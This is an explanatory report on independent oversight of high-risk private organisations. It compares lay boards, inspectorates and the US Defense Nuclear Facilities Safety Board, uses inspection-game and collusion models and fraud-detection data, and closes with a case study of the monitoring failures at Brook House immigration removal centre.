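# Boards or inspectorates: independent oversight of private high-risk organisations

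## What are oversight boards and inspectorates, and how do they differ?

Independent oversight is the scrutiny of an organisation by people who neither work for it nor answer to its managers. Governments usually arrange it where an organisation's failures can hurt people who have no say in how it runs, such as prisoners, patients, bank depositors and the neighbours of a nuclear plant. Many of these organisations are private companies, as are frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. How outsiders should oversee these developers is an open question.

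The two main kinds of overseer are oversight boards and inspectorates. An oversight board is a standing group of appointed members, usually part-time, that watches an organisation from outside and reports on it. A lay board recruits ordinary members of the public, while an expert board recruits people for their technical or professional knowledge. In England and Wales, every prison and immigration removal centre has a lay board called an Independent Monitoring Board. Its volunteers visit throughout the year, may speak to detainees in private, and report to the minister annually.

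An inspectorate is a body of salaried professional inspectors with a legal right to enter, examine and report. The British inspectorate of police is one of the oldest. The first Inspector of Constabulary took office in 1856, and in 2014 the inspectorate began to assess every force each year for effectiveness, efficiency and legitimacy. *Inspection* (2015), by the National Audit Office, which audits UK public spending for Parliament, compares it with the inspectorates of prisons, probation, prosecutors and border control. Together the five had 371 staff in December 2014 and cost about £35 million a year, while the services they inspected spent around £20 billion.

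Auditing and supervision overlap with the work of both boards and inspectorates. An audit checks an organisation's claims or practices against a stated standard and ends in a written conclusion. If someone doubts the auditor, a back-check (an independent repeat of part of the work) can test whether the auditor reported truthfully. Supervision is continuing oversight by officials who may demand information and have discretion over what to do with it. Governments oversee banks this way. Inspectorates come close to auditing when they work through a published list of standards, but keeping staff at a site all year makes their work more like supervision.

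The table compares the designs on nine features. The first column gives the usual pattern for a lay board, and the second is based mainly on the five UK inspectorates. The third describes the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an expert board with a large technical staff. The DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023) sets out the board's legal powers.

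| Feature | Typical lay board | Inspectorate | DNFSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Members of the public, serving a fixed term | Professional staff under a chief inspector | Five nuclear safety experts, with up to 130 staff |
| Pay | None, or a small fee | Salaries | Salaries for staff |
| Time on site | Short visits throughout the year | Two days to four weeks per inspection | All year, through resident inspectors |
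| Right of entry | By law or by agreement | By law | By law at government sites; for contractors, as far as their contract or consent allows |
| Access to records | Mostly records held on site, with limits on personal files | Wide, for the length of the inspection | Whatever the board considers necessary, subject to security clearance and need to know |
| Expertise | General judgement and local knowledge | A mix of technical, sector and inspection skills | Nuclear safety |
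| Comparison across organisations | Weak, since each board knows one site | Strong, through common standards and grades | Strong, across about 100 facilities |
| Duty to publish | Usually an annual report | A report on each inspection, sometimes through a minister | All formal recommendations, except classified matter |
| Power to enforce | None | None in the five UK bodies; some inspectorates elsewhere can impose sanctions | None, but the energy secretary must reply in public |

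### A board with inspectors of its own

The features in any one column don't have to occur together, and the DNFSB is an example. Congress created it in 1988 to advise the Secretary of Energy on safety at the sites that make and maintain nuclear weapons or clean up after them. The Department of Energy both operates and regulates these sites, and it hires contractors to do most of the work. Cary reported in *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff* that about 13,000 people work at Hanford in Washington state, most of them for contractors and subcontractors, and that the number of federal employees overseeing them fell from 305 to 209 in fiscal 2025. DNFSB (2026) found that some weapons contractors carried on significant work with little day-to-day oversight from federal staff during a lapse in federal funding.

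GAO, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress, describes the DNFSB as the only federal agency that independently oversees safety at these facilities, which number about 100 across ten sites. The DNFSB is led by a five-seat board, and its staff do the daily work of an inspectorate. It has about 110 staff, roughly 65 per cent of them in technical posts, according to GAO. They include 14 resident inspectors, who are stationed permanently at one site or assigned to one organisation, and who produced 249 weekly reports in fiscal 2025, according to DNFSB (2026). The nearest counterpart in AI is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems, records or staff.

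Its powers are just as mixed. The board can issue subpoenas and set reporting requirements that bind the Secretary of Energy. It cannot fine anyone or shut anything down, and by statute none of its actions may delay the construction of a new facility. It can make recommendations, which the Secretary must publicly accept or reject in writing within 45 days, extendable to 90. If the Secretary rejects a recommendation, the board reaffirms or revises it, and the Secretary must then send Congress a final decision with reasons.

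The OECD's handbook on public integrity distinguishes answerability, the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct, from enforcement, which is formal action against illegal or ineffective conduct. The DNFSB can demand answers but cannot enforce. The same is true of the UK inspectorates, even though they have salaried staff and rights of entry. They have only "the power of their voice", as the National Audit Office put it, whereas a regulator may also intervene and give directions. The term "inspectorate" therefore does not imply enforcement powers.

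The DNFSB's statute requires the Secretary of Energy to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities, personnel and information. A contractor must do so only to the extent that its contract provides, or otherwise with its consent. A private operator's duty to give access therefore comes from its contract with the government, and imposing the same duty on a company without such a contract would require a law that applies to it directly.

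### Boards inside the company

Some companies have boards of their own that look much like overseers. Holtec International's *Palisades’ Safety Leadership Team Established in Preparation for the Plant’s Restart* (2026) names three members of a Nuclear Safety Review Board for the company's plant in Michigan, including a former chief executive of another nuclear operator. The members have clear expertise, but the owner appointed them and they advise the owner. The Nuclear Company (2026) announced an "independent director" to chair its audit committee. He is independent in the sense that he is not one of the company's executives, but the company chose him and he sits on its board.

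Directors and safety committees are boards, but they sit inside the organisations they oversee. The OECD says that internal controls in public bodies can eliminate most irregularities and give outside overseers information to build on, but may lack the independence and objectivity to investigate wrongdoing. The same is probably true of companies.

Some boards of outsiders only advise and do not oversee. The Department of Energy, for example, has a board of industry and research leaders that meets quarterly and advises the Secretary on policy. Edwards (2026), in *DOE Names New Members to Secretary of Energy Advisory Board*, reports that its responsibilities are solely advisory. It is not responsible for monitoring the department on anyone else's behalf.

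### Concealed problems and the five steps of detection

A concealed problem is a danger or breach that people inside an organisation know about, or could easily find out about, and keep from outsiders. This includes problems that a manager avoids learning about by not asking. An unnoticed problem is one that nobody has seen or whose meaning nobody has understood. An overseer mostly needs skill to find an unnoticed problem, and the organisation has good reason to help. When a problem is concealed, someone inside already knows about it and someone, possibly the same person, wants to keep it from outsiders, so access and insiders' willingness to talk matter more than technical skill.

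Real cases can be hard to classify. At the Pantex Plant in Texas, where contractors assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons, workers alleged problems with the quality assurance of components that keep the explosives safe. The DNFSB investigated and identified 19 opportunities to improve safety. The workers had seen cause for concern before the DNFSB did, whether or not anyone had tried to hide it.

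Five steps of detection lie between a problem and its remedy, and an overseer can fail at any of them. The DNFSB's recent history includes an example for each.

1. Gaining access. The overseer has to get into the building, the files or the meeting. DNFSB (2026), in a letter to Congress of 10 July, said that access problems had prevented a review of the electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives at Pantex from stray current.
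2. Looking in the right place. On a large site, entry is worth little to someone who does not know what is happening where. The DNFSB's staff used to receive schedules of subcritical experiments, underground tests in Nevada that combine nuclear material with high explosive but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that runs the weapons programme, refused to hand over the latest one.
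3. Recognising the sign. Geological faults cross the tunnels where these experiments take place. As Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* recounts, DNFSB scientists found displaced rock and slickensides, the marks that rock surfaces leave when they slide past each other, and inferred that past movements could have reached 17 feet or more. A lay visitor would probably have seen a tunnel wall.
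4. Reporting it. In the summer of 2026 the DNFSB stopped posting its resident inspectors' weekly reports while it worked with the department on a review of sensitive documents, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.
5. Getting someone to act. The Nevada faults have been on record since at least 1989. The DNFSB wrote to the energy secretary in 2024 that nobody had evaluated whether they were active, and the department answered that December that it was developing plans to investigate. By the DNFSB's account in 2026, no substantive action had followed.

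Each step depends on the one before, so modest weaknesses at each step add up to a large weakness overall. Suppose, as a hypothetical figure, that an overseer who has completed one step goes on to complete the next four times out of five. It would then complete all five about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). For the same reason, an overseer with excellent access but poor follow-up may achieve very little.

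Follow-up was also weak in the UK. The five inspectorates made 13,300 recommendations in two years, and the National Audit Office found that it was often hard to tell whether the inspected bodies had carried them out. None of the five systematically measured its own effect. However, the inspected bodies said that knowing an inspector might visit had a profound effect on behaviour, and managers often tried to meet the known standards beforehand. It is unclear how far this benefit extends to problems that managers would rather hide than fix.

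### What independence consists of

A nominally independent overseer may still depend on the organisation it watches, or on a ministry close to that organisation, to appoint its leaders, fund its work or release its findings. The UK comparison is relevant to all three.

Ministers in effect chose the chief inspectors, although parliamentary committees typically held hearings on candidates. Ministers also set the length of the term, and the National Audit Office noted that a short term can make it hard for a chief inspector to establish independence. Government departments funded the inspectorates. Spending by four of them fell by an average of 9 per cent between 2010–11 and 2014–15, while the budget of the fifth, the police inspectorate, rose by 66 per cent in 2014–15 to pay for the annual inspections that the government wanted. At the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice, the officials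 who handled relations with an inspectorate worked in the directorate responsible for policy in the sector it inspected.

Control of the report was the most contentious issue. Four of the inspectorates published their own reports. From January 2014, however, the Home Secretary published those of the Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, much of whose work was inspecting the Home Office. That year, publication took between 43 and 163 days after the Home Secretary received the agreed text. The Home Secretary could also remove passages on national security grounds, and did so four times. The chief inspector thought the delays risked making inspection less effective and contributed to a sense that his independence was being compromised.

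However, the National Audit Office found that chief inspectors, once in post, carried out their inspections independently, regardless of who had set the programme. Formal controls seem to affect what an inspectorate can afford to inspect and when its reports are published more than what its inspectors write. Looking only at these controls also misses capture, in which an overseer gradually comes to favour the interests or share the outlook of the organisation it oversees. This can happen even when the rules of appointment are impeccable.

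On paper, the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) is more independent. The president nominates its members and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to one party, and none may have a significant financial relationship with the Department of Energy or its contractors. Congress authorises its funding each year. The board publishes its own recommendations, though the Secretary of Energy sees each draft at least 30 days before the final version.

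None of this obliges anyone to fill the seats. In January 2025 a retirement left two members, one short of a quorum, and that November the board's inspector general reported that the Senate had received no nominations (DNFSB OIG, 2025). By then the acting chairman's term had also expired. The statute lets a member stay past the end of a term only if leaving would cost the board its quorum, which it had already lost, so this exception did not apply. *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (Nuclear News, 2025) reported that his departure left Patricia Lee as the only member. The law allows a chair without a quorum to issue recommendations for up to a year, but only if another member concurs, so Lee cannot issue any alone. GAO had warned that the board would lose this ability if it fell to one member. According to The Spokesman-Review, however, GAO had seen no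 evidence that safety had eroded while the board lacked a quorum. The staff and resident inspectors had kept working, which is one advantage of the hybrid.

But they could not compel the department to keep talking to them. In January 2026 the DNFSB's *Report to Congress* (2026) complained of delays but recorded no formal refusals. By July the DNFSB had counted eight refusals in six months, several of them withdrawals of access that its staff had long had. The department said that some of the material concerned facilities outside the board's remit and that some was "deliberative or pre-decisional". The statute may support the first reason, because it lets the Secretary refuse information to a person who does not need it for his or her duties. The second is harder to reconcile with the text. The statute forbids the board to publish deliberative material that it receives, so Congress evidently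 expected the board to receive some.

Independence therefore depends on access as well as on appointment, funding and control of the report, and access is the element that the overseen organisation can most easily withdraw. The statute's procedure for a refusal is for the board and the Secretary each to report to Congress every six months. Neugeboren (2026) was still reporting on the dispute in late November, in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*.

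## How do hidden problems come to light?

Outsiders learn of a concealed problem when an overseer finds it by visiting, reading records and testing equipment, or when someone who knows about it tips off an overseer, a journalist or the police. Searching requires access and skill, while a tip-off requires an insider who is willing to talk and an outsider whom the insider trusts. Inspectors can use tips to decide where to look, and their visits can give staff a chance to speak in private.

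### The inspection game

Game theorists describe search with a simple model called the inspection game. An organisation decides whether to hide a problem, and an overseer decides whether to inspect. Suppose that hiding the problem saves the organisation an amount g, such as the cost of a repair. Let q be the chance that the overseer inspects, d the chance that an inspection detects the problem, and p the penalty if it does. The expected penalty is q × d × p, so hiding pays unless

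q × d × p > g.

For example, suppose g is £2 million, p is £20 million and d is 0.4. The expected penalty from an inspection is then £8 million (0.4 × £20 million), so hiding a problem stops being profitable when q rises above 0.25 (£2 million ÷ £8 million). This assumes that the organisation keeps its gain even when the overseer catches it. If it must also give up the gain, the threshold falls to about 0.23.

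A weakness at any of the five steps of detection changes the result. Access affects q, looking in the right place and recognising the sign determine d, and p depends on whether the overseer reports the problem and someone acts on the report. If the organisation learns the date of an inspection and tidies up, so that d falls to 0.1, the expected penalty is only £2 million even if the inspection is certain, which equals the gain. The UK inspectorates and the DNFSB cannot impose penalties, so for them p is embarrassment plus whatever another authority chooses to do. With a penalty of £4 million and the original d of 0.4, hiding the problem would pay even if an inspector came every time.

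A manager who decides to hide a problem may also face different risks from the organisation. Someone who expects to collect a bonus and leave within two years has little reason to fear a fine that the company pays in the fifth year.

Overseers also have to weigh costs. Suppose that an inspection costs £50,000 and has a 40 per cent chance of finding a hidden problem, and that the overseer values a detection at £1 million. An inspection is then worth its cost only if the chance that the organisation is hiding something exceeds 12.5 per cent (£50,000 ÷ £400,000). When hiding is rarer than that, the overseer has reason to inspect less, which makes hiding problems worthwhile again. The game settles when the overseer inspects 25 per cent of the time and organisations hide problems 12.5 per cent of the time, because neither side then gains by changing course.

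In this version of the game, doubling the penalty lets the overseer inspect half as often, but organisations go on hiding problems at the same rate. The overseer avoids this result by committing in advance to inspect more than a quarter of the time, whatever it expects to find. A legal duty to inspect can provide that commitment, as long as the exact dates stay secret.

### What frequent visits can and cannot do

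Lay boards visit more often than inspectorates, and frequency can make up for some lack of expertise. Suppose that a visitor has a 1 per cent chance of noticing a problem on any one visit and that the visits are independent. The chance of noticing it at least once in 200 visits is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. About 51 visits would give the same chance of detection as one inspection with a 40 per cent chance. Frequent visitors are also more likely to be present when something brief happens. A two-week inspection every two years covers about 2 per cent of days, whereas a board that visits on 100 days a year covers 27 per cent.

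But this advantage shrinks quickly when staff hide the signs. If the chance of detection falls to 0.05 per cent a visit, the chance of detecting the problem in 200 visits is only about 10 per cent. Getting back to 87 per cent would take about 4,000 visits, or 20 years at 200 visits a year. More visits do not help if the visitor cannot recognise the sign, because the chance of detection is zero on every visit.

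Assuming that visits are independent also overstates how much they detect. Members of one board tend to miss the same things, and they may follow the same route at the same hours. Suppose that the board has a 2 per cent chance per visit of noticing each of half of all concealed problems, and can never notice the other half. The average chance is still 1 per cent a visit, but 200 visits now detect only 49 per cent of problems, and no number of visits would detect more than half. Sending a different sort of visitor would help more than sending the same people again.

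### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best records of who first exposed a hidden problem come from corporate fraud, because lawsuits and news coverage document how cases came to light. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. According to their October 2009 manuscript, they began with 2,171 securities class actions, lawsuits that shareholders bring as a group. They kept US companies with at least $750 million in assets, removed suits that courts had dismissed or that looked frivolous, and ended with 216 cases. These are alleged frauds, because the companies settled before any verdict.

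For each case they searched about 800 news articles for whoever first set the exposure in motion. By this test, Enron was exposed by the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not by Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the Enron whistleblower. The company's own managers or directors came first in 64 cases, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table breaks down the remaining 152 cases, in which other people or bodies came first, including employees below management. Its last column gives more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements.

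| Who first exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| News media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and similar bodies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
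| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Employees lead the list, but they exposed only 12 per cent of all 216 cases. The true figure may be higher, because an employee may have secretly tipped off the journalist or analyst who got the credit. Dyck and colleagues credited 22 cases to short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, but inferred 17 of these from unusually high short selling before the news broke.

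Of the groups in the table, industry regulators are the closest to an inspectorate, and they exposed twice as many cases as the SEC, the federal securities regulator. Dyck and colleagues point out that an industry regulator may come across a fraud while using its powers for another purpose. An employee may also come across misconduct during ordinary work. Someone searching from outside, by contrast, has to start with public documents.

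However, access alone does not explain who speaks up. Auditors see a company's internal records, yet they exposed fewer cases than journalists. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within months, compared with about 15 per cent of auditors at companies where someone else exposed it. An explicit duty to look may help. After a new US auditing standard in October 2002 increased auditors' responsibility for detecting fraud, their share of cases rose from 6 to 24 per cent. But Enron and WorldCom collapsed at about the same time, which may have frightened auditors into taking more care. In an earlier draft by Dyck and colleagues (2007), which gives somewhat different shares, people and bodies with an explicit mandate to detect fraud discovered only 35 per cent of cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law that followed these scandals, and slightly more than 50 per cent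 after it.

Employees who expose problems can suffer for it. In 45 per cent of the cases that employees exposed, the employee stayed anonymous. In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee was named, the company allegedly fired them, forced them to resign or significantly changed their job. Financial rewards can offset some of this harm. A US law entitles people who report fraud against the government to between 15 and 30 per cent of the money the government recovers, and such claims are common in health care. Employees exposed 41 per cent of health-care frauds and 14 per cent of those in other industries, and the difference persisted when Dyck and colleagues controlled for other features of the industries. They found no sign that the job protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had any effect.

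A problem is also more likely to come to light when more people know about it. If each of 50 people has a 2 per cent chance of telling an outsider, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one will tell is 64 per cent. If only ten people know, it is 18 per cent. Managers who let only a few people know about a problem therefore make a tip-off less likely, even if each of those people is as likely to talk as anyone else.

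*Occupational Fraud 2026* is the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators. It covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips first revealed 43 per cent of the frauds, compared with 15 per cent for internal audit and 13 per cent for management review. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, customers 21 per cent and vendors 11 per cent, so employees' tips revealed about a quarter of the frauds.

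The typical fraud in the survey lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. ACFE reports that active methods, such as surveillance and reconciling accounts, can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones, such as a confession or a call from the police. Surprise audits were among the four controls associated with the largest reductions in both losses and duration. Organisations that arrange surprise audits may also be better run in other ways, so the audits may not explain the whole reduction. Still, these findings suggest that an organisation that waits for a tip may take a long time to discover fraud.

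Whistleblowers who did not use a hotline or other formal channel most often went to their own supervisor, who was the first to hear in 32 per cent of these cases. An outside overseer hears of such a tip only if the supervisor passes it on, and sometimes the supervisor is involved in the problem. At Brook House, a privately run immigration removal centre in England, the public learned from an employee's undercover filming how staff were treating detainees.

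### The cases that nobody counts

Both datasets leave out undetected frauds, so neither can show how likely a tip or a search is to uncover a given problem. Suppose 100 companies are each hiding a fraud, and tips expose 30 of them, inspections expose ten and the other 60 escape. Tips would then have exposed 75 per cent of the known cases but only 30 per cent of all cases. The known cases also don't show what could have exposed the other 60. Everyone who knew may have been complicit or afraid, so that only a search could have helped, or the signs may have been invisible to inspectors, so that only an employee brave enough to speak up could have.

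Dyck and colleagues also note that boards and managers may stop some frauds so early that the public never hears of them, so the 64 cases exposed from within probably understate what internal controls achieve. Lists of detected cases also leave out deterrence, such as when a manager decides not to hide a fault because an inspector might come. Comparing the share of cases each group exposed also doesn't account for employees being on site every working day, while an inspector may come once a year.

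The survey's sample is also distorted, because ACFE asked each investigator about their largest recent case and counted only completed investigations in which the investigator was reasonably sure who was responsible. Occupational fraud is by definition fraud against one's own employer, who may well want to hear about it, whereas with many concealed problems the employer wants to keep the secret. The corporate frauds in the other study are a closer match because managers were often deceiving outsiders. But these were still financial frauds, and a fall in the share price gives investors, analysts and lawyers a reason to investigate that they would not have for, say, the mistreatment of detainees.

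### Why an overseer might collude

The discussion so far assumes that the overseer is honest and willing to look for problems. Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, modelled what can happen without this assumption. A principal, such as a government, relies on a supervisor to report on an agent, such as a company. The supervisor sometimes obtains evidence that the agent would like to suppress, and the agent can offer the supervisor something in return for hiding it from the principal. In the working paper that preceded the article, Tirole argued that such coalitions can considerably reduce both supervisory effort and communication within an organisation.

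A heavier penalty discourages hiding in the inspection game, but it also makes an inspector's silence more valuable to the company. As a simplified example, suppose that a report would cost a company £20 million, so it would spend up to that much to prevent one. Bribes are illegal and favours are clumsy, so suppose also that each pound the company spends is worth only five pence to the inspector. The most it can offer is then worth £1 million to the inspector, who will report honestly only if doing so is worth at least as much, counting promotion, professional pride and the risk of disgrace for keeping quiet. If the penalty rises to £40 million, the most the company can offer is worth £2 million to the inspector.

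An organisation can reward an inspector for not looking for problems at all. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) modelled this kind of collusion in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, and found that the principal, for whom the inspector works, can disregard the danger when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. In practice there may be no explicit bargain. An overseer who has learned that awkward questions spoil a pleasant relationship may stop asking them, and so have no findings to suppress.

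The model predicts that lay boards will rarely suppress problems outright, because a volunteer with no career in the industry wants few things that a company can give. But volunteers also gain little by finding a problem, and looking harder takes up their free time. They are therefore more likely to fail by not looking, and the company offers courtesy and easy access in return. Members of expert boards often come from the industry and may hope to work in it again, so the company has more to offer them.

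Inspectors also have careers that a company can help or harm, but an inspectorate can respond by promoting people who find problems, changing the team, or ordering a second check of their work. The model therefore predicts that inspectorates will resist collusion best where several people see the evidence. The risk of collusion is greatest when one inspector deals with the same company for years, which is an argument for rotating resident inspectors.

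These remedies assume that the principal wants the truth. The Department of Energy may not, because it runs the sites as well as receiving the DNFSB's recommendations. A minister responsible for a failing service may also prefer an inspector who keeps quiet. Better rewards for inspectors do not help if the person setting them would rather not know about problems, so in these cases the overseer needs the right to publish its own findings.

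### Why managers might tell a strict board less

Collusion is a reason to keep overseers at a distance, but Adams and Ferreira (2007) identify a drawback in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*. Their model concerns company directors, who both advise and monitor the chief executive. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but also helps the board monitor more closely. An independent board monitors harder, so the chief executive may tell it less. They conclude that a board friendly to management can sometimes be the best choice.

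Suppose a chief executive gains one unit from good advice on a problem and loses four if the board intervenes. The chief executive will disclose the problem only if the chance of intervention is below 25 per cent. A lenient board that intervenes 20 per cent of the time will therefore learn of the problem from the chief executive, while a strict board that intervenes 50 per cent of the time will have to find it without the chief executive's help.

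Adams later surveyed directors about this in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*. Directors who saw themselves mainly as monitors felt they took less part in boardroom discussion than directors whose chief executive often asked them for advice. This fits the model only loosely, because the survey measured directors' perceptions, and directors who get little information may come to see themselves as monitors because nobody consults them.

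Among outside overseers, an expert board comes closest to the model because it has advice that managers want. If the model is right, managers will bring it technical puzzles but withhold anything that might lead to a damaging report. A lay board has less advice to offer in exchange, so it would lose little technical information by being strict, though it might lose goodwill. Managers will volunteer the least information to an inspectorate that can punish them, so it has to rely on its legal right to records and on staff who are willing to talk.

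The model also supports friendliness less strongly when the problem is serious and managers are hiding it. If the chief executive stood to lose 100 units instead of four by disclosing the problem, he or she would do so only if the chance of intervention were below 1 per cent, and a board that intervened so rarely would provide almost no oversight. Friendly relations are more useful for problems that managers want help solving. One way to keep that benefit is to have one body advise and another oversee. Managers could then consult the advisers freely, as long as they trusted them not to pass on what they heard, but the overseer would have to rely on its own searches and informants.

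## What happened when a lay board and an inspectorate watched the same private detention centre?

Brook House is an immigration removal centre, where the UK government detains people it intends to remove from the country. The men there are not serving a sentence, but the centre is built to the standard of a category B prison, the second most secure type. It opened in 2009 about 200 metres from Gatwick Airport's main runway and can hold 426 men, according to its Independent Monitoring Board (2026). The Home Office, the interior ministry, pays a private company to run it. Serco took over from G4S in May 2020.

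On 4 September 2017 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast footage of staff abusing detainees at Brook House immigration removal centre, which an officer named Callum Tulley had filmed undercover. The government later set up the Brook House Inquiry (2023), chaired by Kate Eves, to investigate events there between 1 April and 31 August 2017. The Brook House Inquiry's *Part C* identifies 19 incidents in those five months in which Eves found credible evidence of acts or omissions that could amount to torture or to inhuman or degrading treatment. A public inquiry may not rule on civil liability, so these findings are not verdicts against anyone. The gravest incident, according to AOL's *Physical and verbal abuse found in Brook House immigration removal centre inquiry*, involved pressure on the neck of a detainee in extreme distress.

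Eves rejected the explanation that a small minority of staff were mainly to blame. She wrote that it minimised what had happened and distanced the Home Office and G4S from their responsibility for the culture (quoted by the law firm DPG, 2023). Hindpal Singh Bhui, who leads inspections of immigration detention for HM Inspectorate of Prisons, told the inquiry that other staff had known about the bad behaviour and said nothing.

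Neither the lay board nor the inspectorate monitoring the centre identified the abuse. The Brook House Inquiry's *D.11 Inspection and monitoring* calls this unsurprising, because monitoring bodies are unlikely to witness such events directly. The inquiry therefore judged both bodies mainly by how they handled less obvious signs.

### The lay board

The Independent Monitoring Board at Brook House had nine members. By law, they could enter any part of the centre at any time, speak to any detainee in private and read almost any record held there. According to the Brook House Inquiry's *Independent Monitoring Boards*, they visited 205 times in 2017, counting weekly rounds, meetings and attendance at serious incidents.

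A visitor with a 1 per cent chance of noticing a problem on each visit, as in the earlier example, would probably notice it within 200 visits. The board's failure doesn't prove that its members were less observant than that. If they spread their visits evenly over the year, about 86 fell between April and August, and 86 such visits would miss a problem 42 per cent of the time (0.99⁸⁶ ≈ 0.42). The board's own documents are better evidence of what went wrong.

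In practice, the board had less access than the law allowed. Under Rule 35 of the Detention Centre Rules, a doctor must report any detainee whose health is likely to suffer in detention, who may be suicidal or who may have been a victim of torture. A low number of reports can mean that doctors are failing to flag people at risk. The board asked the Home Office for detailed figures on these reports but did not get them. Jacqueline Colbran, who chaired the board, accepted that it was entitled to the figures and that she could have done more to get them. Eves held the Home Office responsible for the underlying failure, but found Colbran too willing to accept its excuses.

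Few tips were likely to reach the board either. Some former detainees told the inquiry that they had never heard of it, and the forms for contacting it were often missing from the wings. Others saw its members as part of the system, partly because they could walk around so freely. The access that helped members search may therefore have made detainees less willing to talk to them. Having a Home Office employee take the minutes at board meetings probably did not help.

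The members' weekly reports described the centre wing by wing, then covered areas such as the kitchen and the gym. Some reports were brief and vague. This area-by-area format works well for recording a broken shower, but less well for spotting a pattern in how officers treat people.

Members could also review footage of officers using force and the related paperwork, which the centre did not always send without being asked. But nobody had trained them to judge whether force was lawful. Their only related training was a session in which an officer taught them to defend themselves. A member who watched a restraint might have found it distressing without knowing whether it broke the rules.

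Even when members recognised a danger, the board did not press managers hard about it. In May 2017 two members separately noted that healthcare staff were too busy to assess new arrivals in time, which could put vulnerable people at risk. At the monthly meeting the vice chair asked whether anyone had noticed any effects from the rise in population. The centre's deputy director replied that he was not aware of any issues, and the minutes record no further challenge.

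The board's annual report for 2016 raised some concerns, including access to mental healthcare and a plan to put a third bed in some cells. But it called Brook House "a well-run establishment" and praised the managers' openness. On 14 November 2016, after the board had seen the inspectorate's initial findings, Colbran emailed Singh Bhui to say that it was "a shame" that no rating was higher than "reasonably good". Eves called this an entirely inappropriate attempt to influence the inspectors, although Colbran denied intending to do so.

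This looks like capture, but the models of collusion described earlier do not explain it well. The members were volunteers, and there is no sign that G4S offered them anything. They seem to have adopted the managers' view of the centre by spending time with them. The Brook House Inquiry heard that managers distrusted the Gatwick Detainees Welfare Group, a charity whose visitors spoke with detainees directly, and that the board let this affect its own view of the charity. When the charity raised the case of a detainee whose age was in dispute, the board replied that the matter was outside its remit. Taking the managers' side distanced the board from people who might have told it things the managers would not.

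### The inspectorate

HM Inspectorate of Prisons did not inspect Brook House during the five months that the inquiry examined. Its previous inspection had finished by mid-November 2016, more than four months before that period began. Its inspectors therefore could not have seen the 19 incidents, though they had a chance to notice conditions in which abuse could happen.

The inspection was unannounced and lasted two weeks. Inspectors gathered detainees' views and studied records in the first week, and the full team arrived in the second, so only the first week was a surprise. Tulley and a former head of Tinsley House, the neighbouring centre, told the inquiry that managers used the time before the full team came to make Brook House look better, for instance by misrepresenting staffing levels. Ben Saunders, the senior G4S manager, denied taking artificial steps, and Singh Bhui said inspectors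 allowed for such efforts. Eves could not decide between these accounts. Staffing was in any case higher than usual, because Tinsley House had closed for refurbishment and its officers had moved to Brook House.

The inspectors rated Brook House "reasonably good" on all four of their tests, which cover safety, respect, activities, and preparation for removal and release. In their terms, this meant that detainees had poor outcomes in only a small number of areas. Saunders took it as a very positive report. Yet the inspectors had collected a good deal of evidence that pointed the other way, as the Brook House Inquiry's *HM Inspectorate of Prisons* sets out:

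- In a survey, 37 per cent of detainees said that they felt unsafe.
- Twenty-two said that a member of staff had victimised them, by insult or assault, and four said that staff had physically abused them.
- In group interviews, detainees said that some staff were rude and that they had no faith in the complaints system.
- One survey respondent wrote that when people tried to hang themselves, staff said they were faking it.
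- Video recordings showed some officers using unnecessary and excessive force.

The published report mentioned the excessive force, but recommended only that all force be necessary, proportionate and competently applied. G4S replied that this was already the case. The inspectors made no recommendation about the 37 per cent, because detainees at other removal centres gave similar answers. Comparing sites is one of an inspectorate's main advantages over a lay board, but it will not reveal mistreatment that is common to many centres, and here it made a disturbing figure look ordinary.

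The inspectors also made mistakes in areas where they should have had an advantage over volunteers. They judged the governance of the use of force to be very good, although Eves found no positive evidence that G4S was then holding the meetings meant to scrutinise it. They defined Rule 35 incorrectly in their report and did not mention that doctors had made no reports about suicidal detainees.

### The corroboration problem

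Inspectors left much of the adverse evidence out of the 2016 report because of a rule they call triangulation, under which at least two other sources should support the first before they reach a finding. The inspectorate drew on five kinds of source: observation, the survey of detainees, discussions with detainees, discussions with staff and relevant third parties, and documents. In a paper considered by the inquiry, the Strategic Public Law Clinic called the rule systemically unfair, because three of the five come from the institution.

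For example, an officer might hit a detainee in a cell. The officer is unlikely to do it in front of an inspector, colleagues may deny it, and the officer writes the record. That leaves the survey and the discussions with detainees. If each kind of evidence counts as one source, the allegation has only two of the three sources the rule requires, unless someone such as a charity visitor can support it. Inspectors also can't follow up a survey answer, because the survey is anonymous.

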